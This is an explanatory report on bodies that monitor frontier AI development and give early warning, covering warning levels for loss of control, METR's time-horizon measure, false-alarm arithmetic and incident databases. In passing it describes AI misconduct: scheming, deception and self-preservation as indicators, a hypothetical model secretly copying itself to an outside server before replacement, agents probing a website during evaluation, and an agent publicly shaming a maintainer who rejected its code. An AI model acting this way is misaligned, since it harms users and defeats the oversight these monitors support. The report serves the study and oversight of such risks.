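# Organisations that monitor frontier AI development and give early warning

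## What early warning of AI progress is, and four kinds of body that try to give it

Early warning of AI progress means noticing that the most advanced AI systems are about to gain an important ability, or have just gained one, and telling people who can still do something about it. The organisations that attempt this include government institutes that test models, non-profits that companies give inside access, university projects, policy research centres and databases of accidents.

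The vocabulary of early warning comes from disaster planning and weather forecasting. *Early warning system*, a definition published by the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning by an official source, and readiness to respond. According to the entry, the whole system may fail if one element does. A monitor that accurately detects a change in AI therefore hasn't given early warning in the UN's sense if nobody is ready to respond.

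### Terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability. That level keeps rising, so lawmakers have looked for something easier to check. California's law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, passed $500 million the year before. These definitions give monitors a clear list of companies, but the list will become outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year from now, and a company that trained nothing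 bigger would fall outside the definition.

A *capability change* is a gain in what AI models can do that is large enough to alter a decision about safety, security or policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND: AI systems that finish multi-week software projects on their own, and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. They argue that either one should make planners revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

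An *early warning* is a statement that a capability change is coming or has just begun, made while there is still time to act. The US National Weather Service also includes events that have already begun. In its *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions*, it uses "warning" when a hazardous event is happening or very probable, and "watch" when the risk has grown but the place or timing is still uncertain.

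*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the moment its subject takes effect. The National Weather Service's *Lead Time* (2020) defines it almost identically, as the time from the forecast to the event. For AI, it is hard to decide which moment counts. Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 April and the public gets it on 1 September. A warning on 1 June has three months of lead time on anything outsiders might do with the model, but is two months late for anything the model does inside the company. A lead time therefore means little without a named effect. It also has to be longer than the time needed to respond, so three months is too short for a ministry that needs six.

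Evaluation, auditing and forecasting all overlap with early warning, but a body can do any of them well without warning anyone. An evaluation tests what a particular model can do at the time of the test. An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a standard, on formal terms. People often mistake evaluations for audits, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had to correct this impression of its own work. The older post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the organisation describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, which lacked the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought third-party evaluators should have.

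Forecasters estimate when something will happen, often years ahead. Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI researchers put the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous survey did. Planners can use that estimate, but it won't change in the week when a company's unreleased model starts doing something new. To catch such changes, Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends", and they warn that annual assessments will be too slow if the big changes come in the late 2020s.

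### The 2021 proposal

Much of this goes back to an August 2021 working paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to track AI. Jess Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, then a new company. They complained that facial recognition, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms had each caught governments by surprise, although all three had been in development for over a decade.

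Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is measuring repeatedly so that changes show up. They use face recognition as an example. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and in 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Both studies were useful, but each covered a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted measurement to be continuous.

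They divide what governments should measure into systems already in use and new capabilities on their way. For systems in use, governments could measure robustness, biases and the harm the systems do. For new capabilities, they could count papers to see where researchers' attention is going, follow scores on standard tests, and track the computing power, data, talent and money going into AI. They could also closely follow fields that matter to them, such as AI that attacks or defends software without human help.

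Universities and private firms could do the parts of the work that need deep technical skill. But the paper argues that government should choose the objectives itself and keep the core infrastructure, such as the combined datasets, search tools and indexes, in-house. Otherwise the results won't fit the decisions officials face, and the state will never acquire people who understand the technology.

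The early warning was to come mostly from tracking the inputs to AI development. Training language models with more computing power had reliably increased their potential for benefit and harm, so a government that could see who was using a lot of it would know who was likely to build highly capable systems next. A sudden rise in papers on using AI for hacking could also prompt spending on cyber defence before anyone used the techniques.

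Whittlestone and Clark also warned that the most likely failure of their scheme was that a government would fund a measurement body that never connected to the right parts of government and produced information that didn't suit any particular decision. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilots, each with an official who wanted the results.

The most outdated part is a footnote in which they say that governments would look at what an ordinary customer could see, and would not seek privileged access to company information. That was a reasonable approach in 2021, because a monitor could expect years of notice from reading papers and testing products.

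### Who knows first

Five years later Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and academics including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that much of the data governments need about AI-driven research exists only inside the companies, because the companies use the relevant systems internally first. They cite figures from Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI did while people supervised only in broad terms. In March 2026 the share was 1%, and by August it had reached 26%. A yearly statistical report could have missed the entire rise. The public knows of it because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chan and colleagues call such voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, and want governments to consider making it compulsory.

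Companies know before anyone else what they plan to train, what their unreleased models can do, and how their own staff use those models. When METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, it listed the non-public evidence behind the report's argument: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of staff. Outsiders can reconstruct very little of this evidence. Sarma and colleagues think that inferring the degree of research automation from indirect signs would be far less reliable than having the companies track it themselves.

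A company can have a new model for months before outsiders see it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, mention that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and revision before it released GPT-4. They also asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Only 20 gave a clear answer. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Some interviewees pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting.

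Outsiders can learn more about a model once a company releases it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that users then report problems, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and rivals examine it. None of this happens when a model is used only internally. The internal version may also be more consequential, since staff often work with models that have fewer safeguards and may let them write code in company systems or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the public learns what a released system can do at release or shortly afterwards, but nobody outside can tell whether internal systems go through the same assessment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "internally deployed models" only for those doing privileged work such as AI research, generating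 training data or maintaining core infrastructure.

Papers, incidents and released models reach outsiders late. Chips and buildings can be seen earlier, because a data centre has to exist before anyone can train a model in it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a few large sites hold the great majority of the world's AI computing power and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Outsiders can track these through supply records or satellite images, sometimes well before the model appears. This evidence shows scale, but not whether the resulting model can find software flaws or run experiments. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but one can reject that policy and still accept his warning that, without better visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials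 knew it existed.

### Connectedness and scope

If the earliest evidence is inside companies, much of what a monitoring body can know depends on its contacts. *Connectedness* is how many working ties a body has to developers, decision-makers and other monitoring bodies. A tie is working if something passes along it, such as access to a model, data or a briefing. *Scope* is how many developers, countries and kinds of AI ability the body covers.

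A rough rating needs only six marks:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to developers | Reads what they publish | Talks to staff, or gets occasional access | Sees unreleased models or internal records |
| Tie to decision-makers | None | Briefs officials now and then | Has a standing role and a named recipient |
| Tie to other monitors | None | Reads and cites their work | Shares data or tests jointly |
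| Developers covered | One | Several | Nearly all at the frontier |
| Countries covered | One | Several, but not both the US and China | Both the US and China, at least |
| Kinds of ability covered | One | A few | Most that matter to policy |

It is better to keep the marks separate than to add them up, because in a total, a wide network of other monitors could make up for having nobody in government who reads the reports. Rating each product also works better than rating the organisation, because the same organisation may do very different things.

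METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating outside human control. METR saw the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so its tie to developers scores 2. On its website, METR describes a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also scores 2, and technical help for the European AI Office, which scores 1 or 2 depending on how regular the help is. The scores for scope are lower, with a 1 for covering four companies, a 0 because all four are American, and a 0 because the report concerns a single risk.

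### Four forms

Monitoring bodies come in roughly four forms. The division is a working one, made for comparison, and has no standing in the literature.

A *passive collector* stores what others publish or submit, without testing or questioning. One example is the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020 and which Whittlestone and Clark held up as a model for tracking harm. The term "passive" comes from public health, where, as Johnson and Bovbjerg explain in *Surveillance*, a textbook chapter, passive surveillance means waiting for disease reports to arrive and active surveillance means going out to look for cases. Active surveillance generally gives more complete data but costs more. The law obliges doctors to report cases, yet *Enhancing Surveillance*, a manual from the CDC, the US public health agency, says the reports that come in are usually incomplete.

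An *observatory* measures the same things repeatedly and publishes the series. Stanford University's AI Index does this each year. Its 2021 edition, which Whittlestone and Clark cite, found that computer vision made up 31.7% of the AI preprints posted in 2020 on the main public server. Anyone can produce such a count without companies' cooperation, and it covers every country whose researchers post papers there.

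A *think tank*, such as RAND, interprets evidence and advises decision-makers. In a typical think-tank report, written for RAND, Sarma and colleagues assess surveys, prediction markets and computing trends that others produced, then advise planners on how to use them. RAND states that it funded the work from operating income and philanthropy, that funders have no influence over findings, and that it is committed to open publication.

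A *contracted analyst* is an outside expert or firm that examines AI for a client or under an agreement with a developer. METR counts as one because of its company assessments. A contracted analyst need not be paid. METR is funded by donations, although companies give it free access and computing credits.

What each form ought to deliver follows from its position. These are expectations, and any of them could turn out wrong.

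| Form | What it should see | How soon | What it is free to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive collector | Incidents, filings and tips that others send in or publish | After the event, plus the delay in reporting | Everything, if the archive is public; very little, if the law makes submissions confidential |
| Observatory | Papers, test scores, released models, chips, buildings | At release or later for abilities; earlier for construction | Nearly everything, including data and method |
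| Think tank | Published evidence, and what insiders say in interviews | Usually after publication, though it may connect scattered signs before others do | Nearly everything, apart from confidences and some client work |
| Contracted analyst | Unreleased models, internal tests and staff practice, at companies that agree | Before release, if access comes in time | What the agreement allows |

An organisation can combine several of these forms. Besides its company assessments, METR does an observatory's work by publishing a running series on how long a task AI models can complete. In early 2026 it also surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI tools. Sarma and colleagues count RAND itself among the organisations that do some testing of AI capabilities. An organisation's name is also a poor guide to its form. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Policy Observatory,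 but the part that Whittlestone and Clark cite is a database of national AI policies, which is closer to a collection than to a series of measurements. A public body can take any of the four forms. AISI and its American counterpart at NIST, which Sarma and colleagues list as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do much the same kind of testing as private evaluators.

### What closeness costs

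The table shows a trade-off: bodies with closer ties to developers should learn of progress earlier, but cover fewer companies and face more limits on what they can say. Each company requires a separate negotiation and months of staff time, and companies that refuse are not covered. Those that agree will want their secrets kept.

Confidentiality limits what monitoring organisations can say publicly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which cover its non-public access, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, METR worked from an unredacted version, while the public received a redacted one.

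Public bodies can face tighter limits on what they share. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These assessments are directly relevant to early warning, but the office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The anonymised annual report that the office must publish from January 2027 is about safety incidents. The clause that lets the office pass material to the Governor, the Legislature or federal agencies covers incident reports and employees' reports, but not the internal-use summaries. The office may therefore learn of a danger early but has no stated route for passing that information on. Kwon and Casper add that the office receives summaries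 without the underlying test data, and the law gives it no mechanism for verifying them.

Still, organisations that get access to companies don't always stay silent about them. In May 2026 METR publicly reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, by METR's account. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access unprecedented. The access also covered four of the leading companies at once, which is not especially narrow, at least within one country.

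Most of this is METR's description of its own arrangements, and a study of four companies that volunteered is weak evidence about those that didn't. The trade-off can still be tested against cases with known dates. Bodies with inside access should know first, but their public statements should cover fewer companies and show less of the evidence. If an observatory working from public data publishes a warning before evaluators who had seen the model, then either the evaluators got access too late or their agreement kept them from speaking, and a funder would want to know which.

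## Choosing what to watch and when to raise an alarm

A monitoring body should decide what would make it raise an alarm before the evidence arrives. If it waits, its staff will argue over what each new result means while the lead time runs out. Intelligence agencies decide in advance through a procedure called *indications and warning*, which they use to track serious threats as they develop.

Analysts first list the signs that should appear before the event, called *indicators*. For each indicator, they define an *indication*, the evidence that would show the sign has appeared. They then set levels of alarm and assign a response to each level.

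Defining the indication takes the most care. Suppose a monitor is worried about AI agents gaining access nobody gave them. "Agents obtain passwords beyond what their task needs" is an indicator, but a news story about a rogue agent isn't enough to count as an indication. The monitor could require a log of an agent taking a password that its task didn't need and that no user had told it to take. Someone other than the person who reported the log would have to confirm it. Without the condition about users, the monitor would count cases of people misusing AI as cases of AI escaping control.

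### Indicators and levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt the procedure to one danger. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and by loss of control they mean that an AI system departs from its authorised limits so far that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators:

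- *Scheming*: covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend while appearing to behave as they wish.
- *Manipulation*: singling out and exploiting vulnerable users, or working on human operators.
- *Deception*: systematically giving people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- *Self-preserving behaviour*: acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: getting access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the system may have.
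- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing an unintended goal that worked in training and fails or does harm in new situations.
- *Model and behaviour drift*: gradually losing good behaviour over successive deployments.

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. The table summarises what each level requires and adds who would hold the evidence and how a monitor or government might respond. These responses are only illustrations, since the Institute promised concrete measures in later publications.

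| Level | What must have happened | Who would hold the evidence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicator has appeared anywhere | Nobody can show this directly; it depends on how hard people have looked | Keep testing |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Researchers and company test teams | Repeat the test on other models |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator | Researchers, users, the developer concerned | Ask the developer for logs; brief a named official |
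| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across deployments | Several companies, whose records someone has to compare | Restrict the affected use until the developer finds the cause |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Companies, incident databases, victims | Suspend the model; start the emergency plan |
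| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail, and harm is large | Everyone can see it | Contain the damage |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the framework, Verma says the levels should help policymakers identify when to pause and intervene before the risk grows. For a monitor starting now, only the steps to Levels 3 and 4 can still serve as warnings. Level 1 requires that indications appear exclusively in research, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products. By their evidence, the world is at Level 2 or above. Level 5 comes too late to count as a warning. Detecting the steps to Levels 3 and 4 depends on incident records that companies mostly hold.

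The levels also overlap. Several laboratory findings about deception, with no incident in real use, satisfy both Level 1 and Level 2. The summary of Level 4 lists four conditions without specifying whether one is enough or all must hold. If one is enough, a single case could easily reach Level 4, because one act can match several indicators. For example, a model that secretly copies itself to an outside server before it is replaced has arguably shown scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition. A body that adopts the framework should itself specify whether Level 4 requires one condition or all four.

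A larger limitation is that the levels depend mostly on how common the bad behaviour is and little on how capable the model is. The same lie is more worrying from a model that can break into a company network. Counting incidents works if loss of control develops gradually, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider most likely. If they are wrong, the world could go straight from Level 2 to Level 5. They acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check the levels against past cases. They drew mainly on four closed expert meetings between April and October 2025, along with interviews and two crisis exercises, so the framework is best treated as structured expert judgement.

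Emergency plans are also scarce. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes loss of control as an increasingly plausible and unaddressed risk, and recommends comprehensive response protocols. Until a government has such protocols, a monitor that announces Level 4 will have no emergency response to trigger.

### Five kinds of surprise

A list of indicators for loss of control would miss other dangers, such as a cheap new drone or a sudden rise in the number of people using AI to commit fraud. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, sort surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they occur. Each kind needs different indicators. The historical examples below are theirs, and the AI indicators are suggestions.

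*Emergence* is a breakthrough that overturns accepted science. In 1982 the discovery of prions, infectious agents without DNA or RNA, contradicted the dominant view of infection and eventually changed how countries handled food and blood. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that early reports of such breakthroughs are hard to tell from error or hype. A good indicator for AI is therefore a result that a second tester can repeat, such as a model solving privately held problems that every earlier model failed to solve.

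A *timing* surprise happens when a technology that people expect arrives sooner than they thought it would. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had expected. To anticipate this kind of surprise, a monitor needs a series of measurements with a known rate of growth.

*New use* means that someone applies an existing technology in a way its makers didn't intend, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they made hobby drones drop grenades. Test scores won't reveal a new use, because the ability already existed. Incident reports, records of how people use AI products, and exercises in which experts play the adversary may reveal it.

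*Diffusion* is unexpectedly fast or wide adoption. Electric light took almost 70 years after Edison's bulb to reach most American homes, while language models spread around the world in a few years. User numbers, downloads of free models and prices are suitable indicators.

*Later effects* appear long after a technology is adopted and often in another field, as when asbestos turned out to cause cancer. For AI, they might show up in employment figures, insurance claims or court cases, and collecting these data once a year is probably often enough.

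Langan Riekhof and Lin add that technologies can combine. The internet reached ordinary people only once they had personal computers and smartphones, so a monitor that watched only networks would have underestimated the internet.

Only emergence and timing necessarily involve a capability change. A body that also wants to catch new uses or later effects needs a wider scope and different staff. Consistent with this, Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should follow evidence about what models can do, while workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs.

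Langan Riekhof and Lin think surprises of emergence are becoming less likely, because research is open and papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who had seen the published work. This argument works for a laboratory that publishes its methods, but it is much weaker for a company that uses its best models internally for months and publishes little about how it trained them.

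### METR's time horizon

The best-known indicator for surprises of timing is METR's *time horizon*, the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which uses the time people take on a task to gauge its difficulty.

METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as the human time rises. The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

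p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls off. The time horizon is h: when t equals h, p is one half. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model works unattended for 27 hours. It may need much less time, and it fails half of such tasks.

For most of the measure's history, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days, using models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

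METR needed those new tasks because its old ones were becoming too easy. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that even an enlarged set was close to its limit. When a model solves nearly everything, too few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate starts to fall. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. At the current rate of progress, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than 13 months, so a policymaker could hardly use the estimate to tell which year the model came from.

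Harder tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists do every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of designing them.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks differ from such work in ways METR acknowledges: they are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The November update included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated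 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

OpenAI's internal figures show a similar gap. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Those tasks are about a ninth as long as METR's 27 hours at a similar success rate. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of production code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI does in real work, and that the gap is growing.

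Naam's comparison with OpenAI covers only June to October, too short a period to establish that the gap is growing, but the gap itself looks real. A monitor can still use METR's series if it is careful about what the threshold represents. The benchmark measures something fairly close to the danger from AI that writes or attacks software, where success is easy to check. OpenAI's kind of measurement is closer to the danger from AI that runs a research programme, though outsiders depend on the company to make and publish it. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report such indicators.

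### How much time a warning leaves

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months, which is about 1.8 times in a quarter and 10 times in a year. A model with ten times the time horizon isn't ten times as useful.

Suppose a government wants warning before models reach four times today's level of 27 hours. That would be 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, which is roughly the multi-week software project that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger for rethinking plans. Reaching it takes two doublings, or 7.2 months at the current rate. If the monitoring body needs four months to test, write, review and publish, 3.2 months remain to act. At the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, almost nine months would remain.

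Other delays can use up those 3.2 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may leave a new model unmeasured for some time after release. A company may also have used the model internally for months by then. A three-month delay from either cause would leave about six days.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find where to set the alarm. The ministry in the earlier example needs six months to respond, and publication takes another four, so the alarm has to go off ten months before the threshold, when models are at about a seventh of the dangerous level. For a threshold of 108 hours, that is just under 16 hours. METR's graph had already reached about 16 hours in May 2026, on its older tasks. An alarm at that level would have seemed premature to many people then, but it would have left only the ten months needed.

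An alarm set at the dangerous level itself gives no lead time, so it comes the full ten months late. Officials may still prefer this threshold because an alarm is easier to defend when the danger is already visible.

All of this depends on METR's data, which *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift the 7.2 months by at most about three weeks. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, that equals 4.3 months of progress, so the threshold could be anywhere from 2.9 to 11.5 months away. At the early end of that range, models would pass it before the four-month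 report comes out. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make the date one to two months earlier.

METR's series is a better measure of how fast AI capabilities are improving than of their exact level. A cautious body would set its alarm using the early end of the range and accept more false alarms.

### False alarms and second sources

An early alarm will often be wrong, even when the method behind it is good. As a hypothetical example, suppose an organisation makes 1,000 checks, and a capability change is under way in 50 of them. Its method detects 80% of real changes and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. It would then raise 135 alarms, and 95 of them would be false.

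Suppose a monitoring body makes 1,000 checks, and 50 of them involve a real change. It catches 40 of those changes and raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 checks. Of its 135 alarms, 40 are right, or about 30%, mostly because real changes are rare. Officials who notice that seven in ten alarms are false may stop listening, even though the method has performed as its designers promised.

A second source of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would on average confirm 32 of the 40 correct alarms and 9.5 of the 95 false ones. When both sources raise an alarm, they are right in 32 of 41.5 cases, or about 77%.

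Requiring both sources to agree catches only 32 of the 50 real changes, whereas one source alone caught 40. Acting when either source raises an alarm would catch 48, but only about 21% of those alarms would be right. A sensible compromise is to let one source trigger small steps, such as asking a developer for data or preparing a briefing, and to keep larger steps for when both agree.

The improvement depends on how independent the two sources are. If both rely on the same company statement, the second will repeat the first whether it is right or wrong, and the figure stays at 30%. If they overlap only partly, the improvement is smaller than it would be with full independence. For example, if the second source repeats 90% of the first's correct alarms and half of its false ones, a double alarm is right about 43% of the time.

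A monitor can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both wrote alarmed commentaries on it. A monitor that logged these as three separate warnings would have counted one measurement three times. OpenAI's figures on its own agents are better as a second source, because they come from a different company's tasks and records. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, including time horizons, privately held tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Before counting two signals as separate, a monitor should trace each back to whoever first collected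 the data.

### Vague thresholds and worn-out tests

Words such as "sporadic" and "widespread", which separate the Institute's Level 2 from its Level 4, leave room for argument just when an alarm may be needed. A numerical threshold helps, but only if the measurement is precise enough to show whether it has been crossed. Anthropic set itself a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress. METR's best estimate was almost exactly double, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but someone who wanted to deny that could have pointed to the bottom of the range.

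A monitoring body can solve this by deciding beforehand which part of the range counts. If the top of the range has to pass the line, METR's result clearly triggers the alarm. If the bottom has to pass, the result doesn't trigger it, and Anthropic could be well beyond double speed before the alarm sounds. A body that cares about lead time should choose the top, or the middle if false alarms would do serious harm. It should also name the test and the comparison period, since "progress" can mean several things.

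A precise threshold still fails if the test can't measure that high. On a set of tasks that mostly take people eight hours or less, no model can convincingly reach 108 hours, however good it is, so no alarm is raised. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this limit within two years of release. They also describe test questions leaking into training data, which raises scores without any matching gain in ability. Leaked questions therefore produce false alarms.

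Marcus argued in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that METR's tasks were no longer hard enough only at 50% success and that they left plenty of room at 80%. He is right, and a stricter success rate also suits uses where failure is costly. But switching to it only delays the problem. If b in the formula above is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it reaches the same number of hours two doublings, or 7.2 months, later.

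Monitors therefore have to start preparing replacement tests before the current ones stop being useful. If a new set takes six months to build, models will have improved by a factor of about 3.2 by the time it is ready, and tasks that are merely hard for today's models will be easy. Sarma and colleagues suggest tests that add new questions every month, tests that generate their questions as they run, and private sets under strict access controls. A monitor can also treat the state of its own tests as an indicator, and choose a level at which to start work on the next set.

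## Collecting reports passively: incident databases, legal filings and tip lines

Some AI behaviour becomes known only because a user, a lawyer or an employee notices and reports it. Passive collectors gather these reports, and the upper warning levels for loss of control depend on them.

### From report to record

A passive collector takes in reports, discards irrelevant ones, merges duplicates, then labels and publishes the rest. At the AI Incident Database, people do most of this work. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped cause the event, whether anyone suffered harm or nearly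 did, and whether the evidence is adequate. One good source is enough, and editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true. Later articles about the same event go into the existing record.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) criticised incident databases for leaving out near misses and anticipated risks. The databases' current rules do admit near misses, but narrowly. An incident counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. Editors also normally exclude errors that stay inside testing and security flaws that have been demonstrated but not exploited. These exclusions make sense for a history of harm, but they make the databases less useful for early warning, since a dangerous ability may first appear in a test.

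The AI Incident Database can include incidents that occur during testing if they affect the outside world. Incident 1828, listed in mid-November 2026, concerns AI agents that tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI while another firm was evaluating them. The database had just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so its numbering has more than doubled in about two years.

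The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automates the process. Software collects news articles and groups those about the same event. AI then writes a summary and classifies the event as an incident, in which harm occurred, or a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 in early December, an increase of roughly 25 a day. The December total was more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database.

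Part of the difference comes from what the OECD includes. Of the top 17 entries on its list on 2 December, seven were about somebody warning of AI risks, including Elon Musk on human extinction and the Greek prime minister on deepfakes. If a monitoring body used this total as an indicator, its own published warnings could raise it. Yet one of the seven was an important warning from the US National Security Agency that AI had revealed weaknesses in current encryption. An analyst reading the entries might have noticed it, but in the total it counted the same as Musk's interviews.

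MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports under five classification schemes and comparing eight models with expert reviewers. The sorting makes the records easier to search but adds no new events, so the tracker and the database count as one source.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. It searches the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system seems to deceive its user or pursue a goal the user didn't want. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the researchers built the prototype. They collected 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420.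 A stronger model scored these from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence, and 895 reached the required score of 5. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents.

Most of these only just qualified, with 516 scoring exactly 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. None scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an AI agent that offered code to a widely used software library. When the volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

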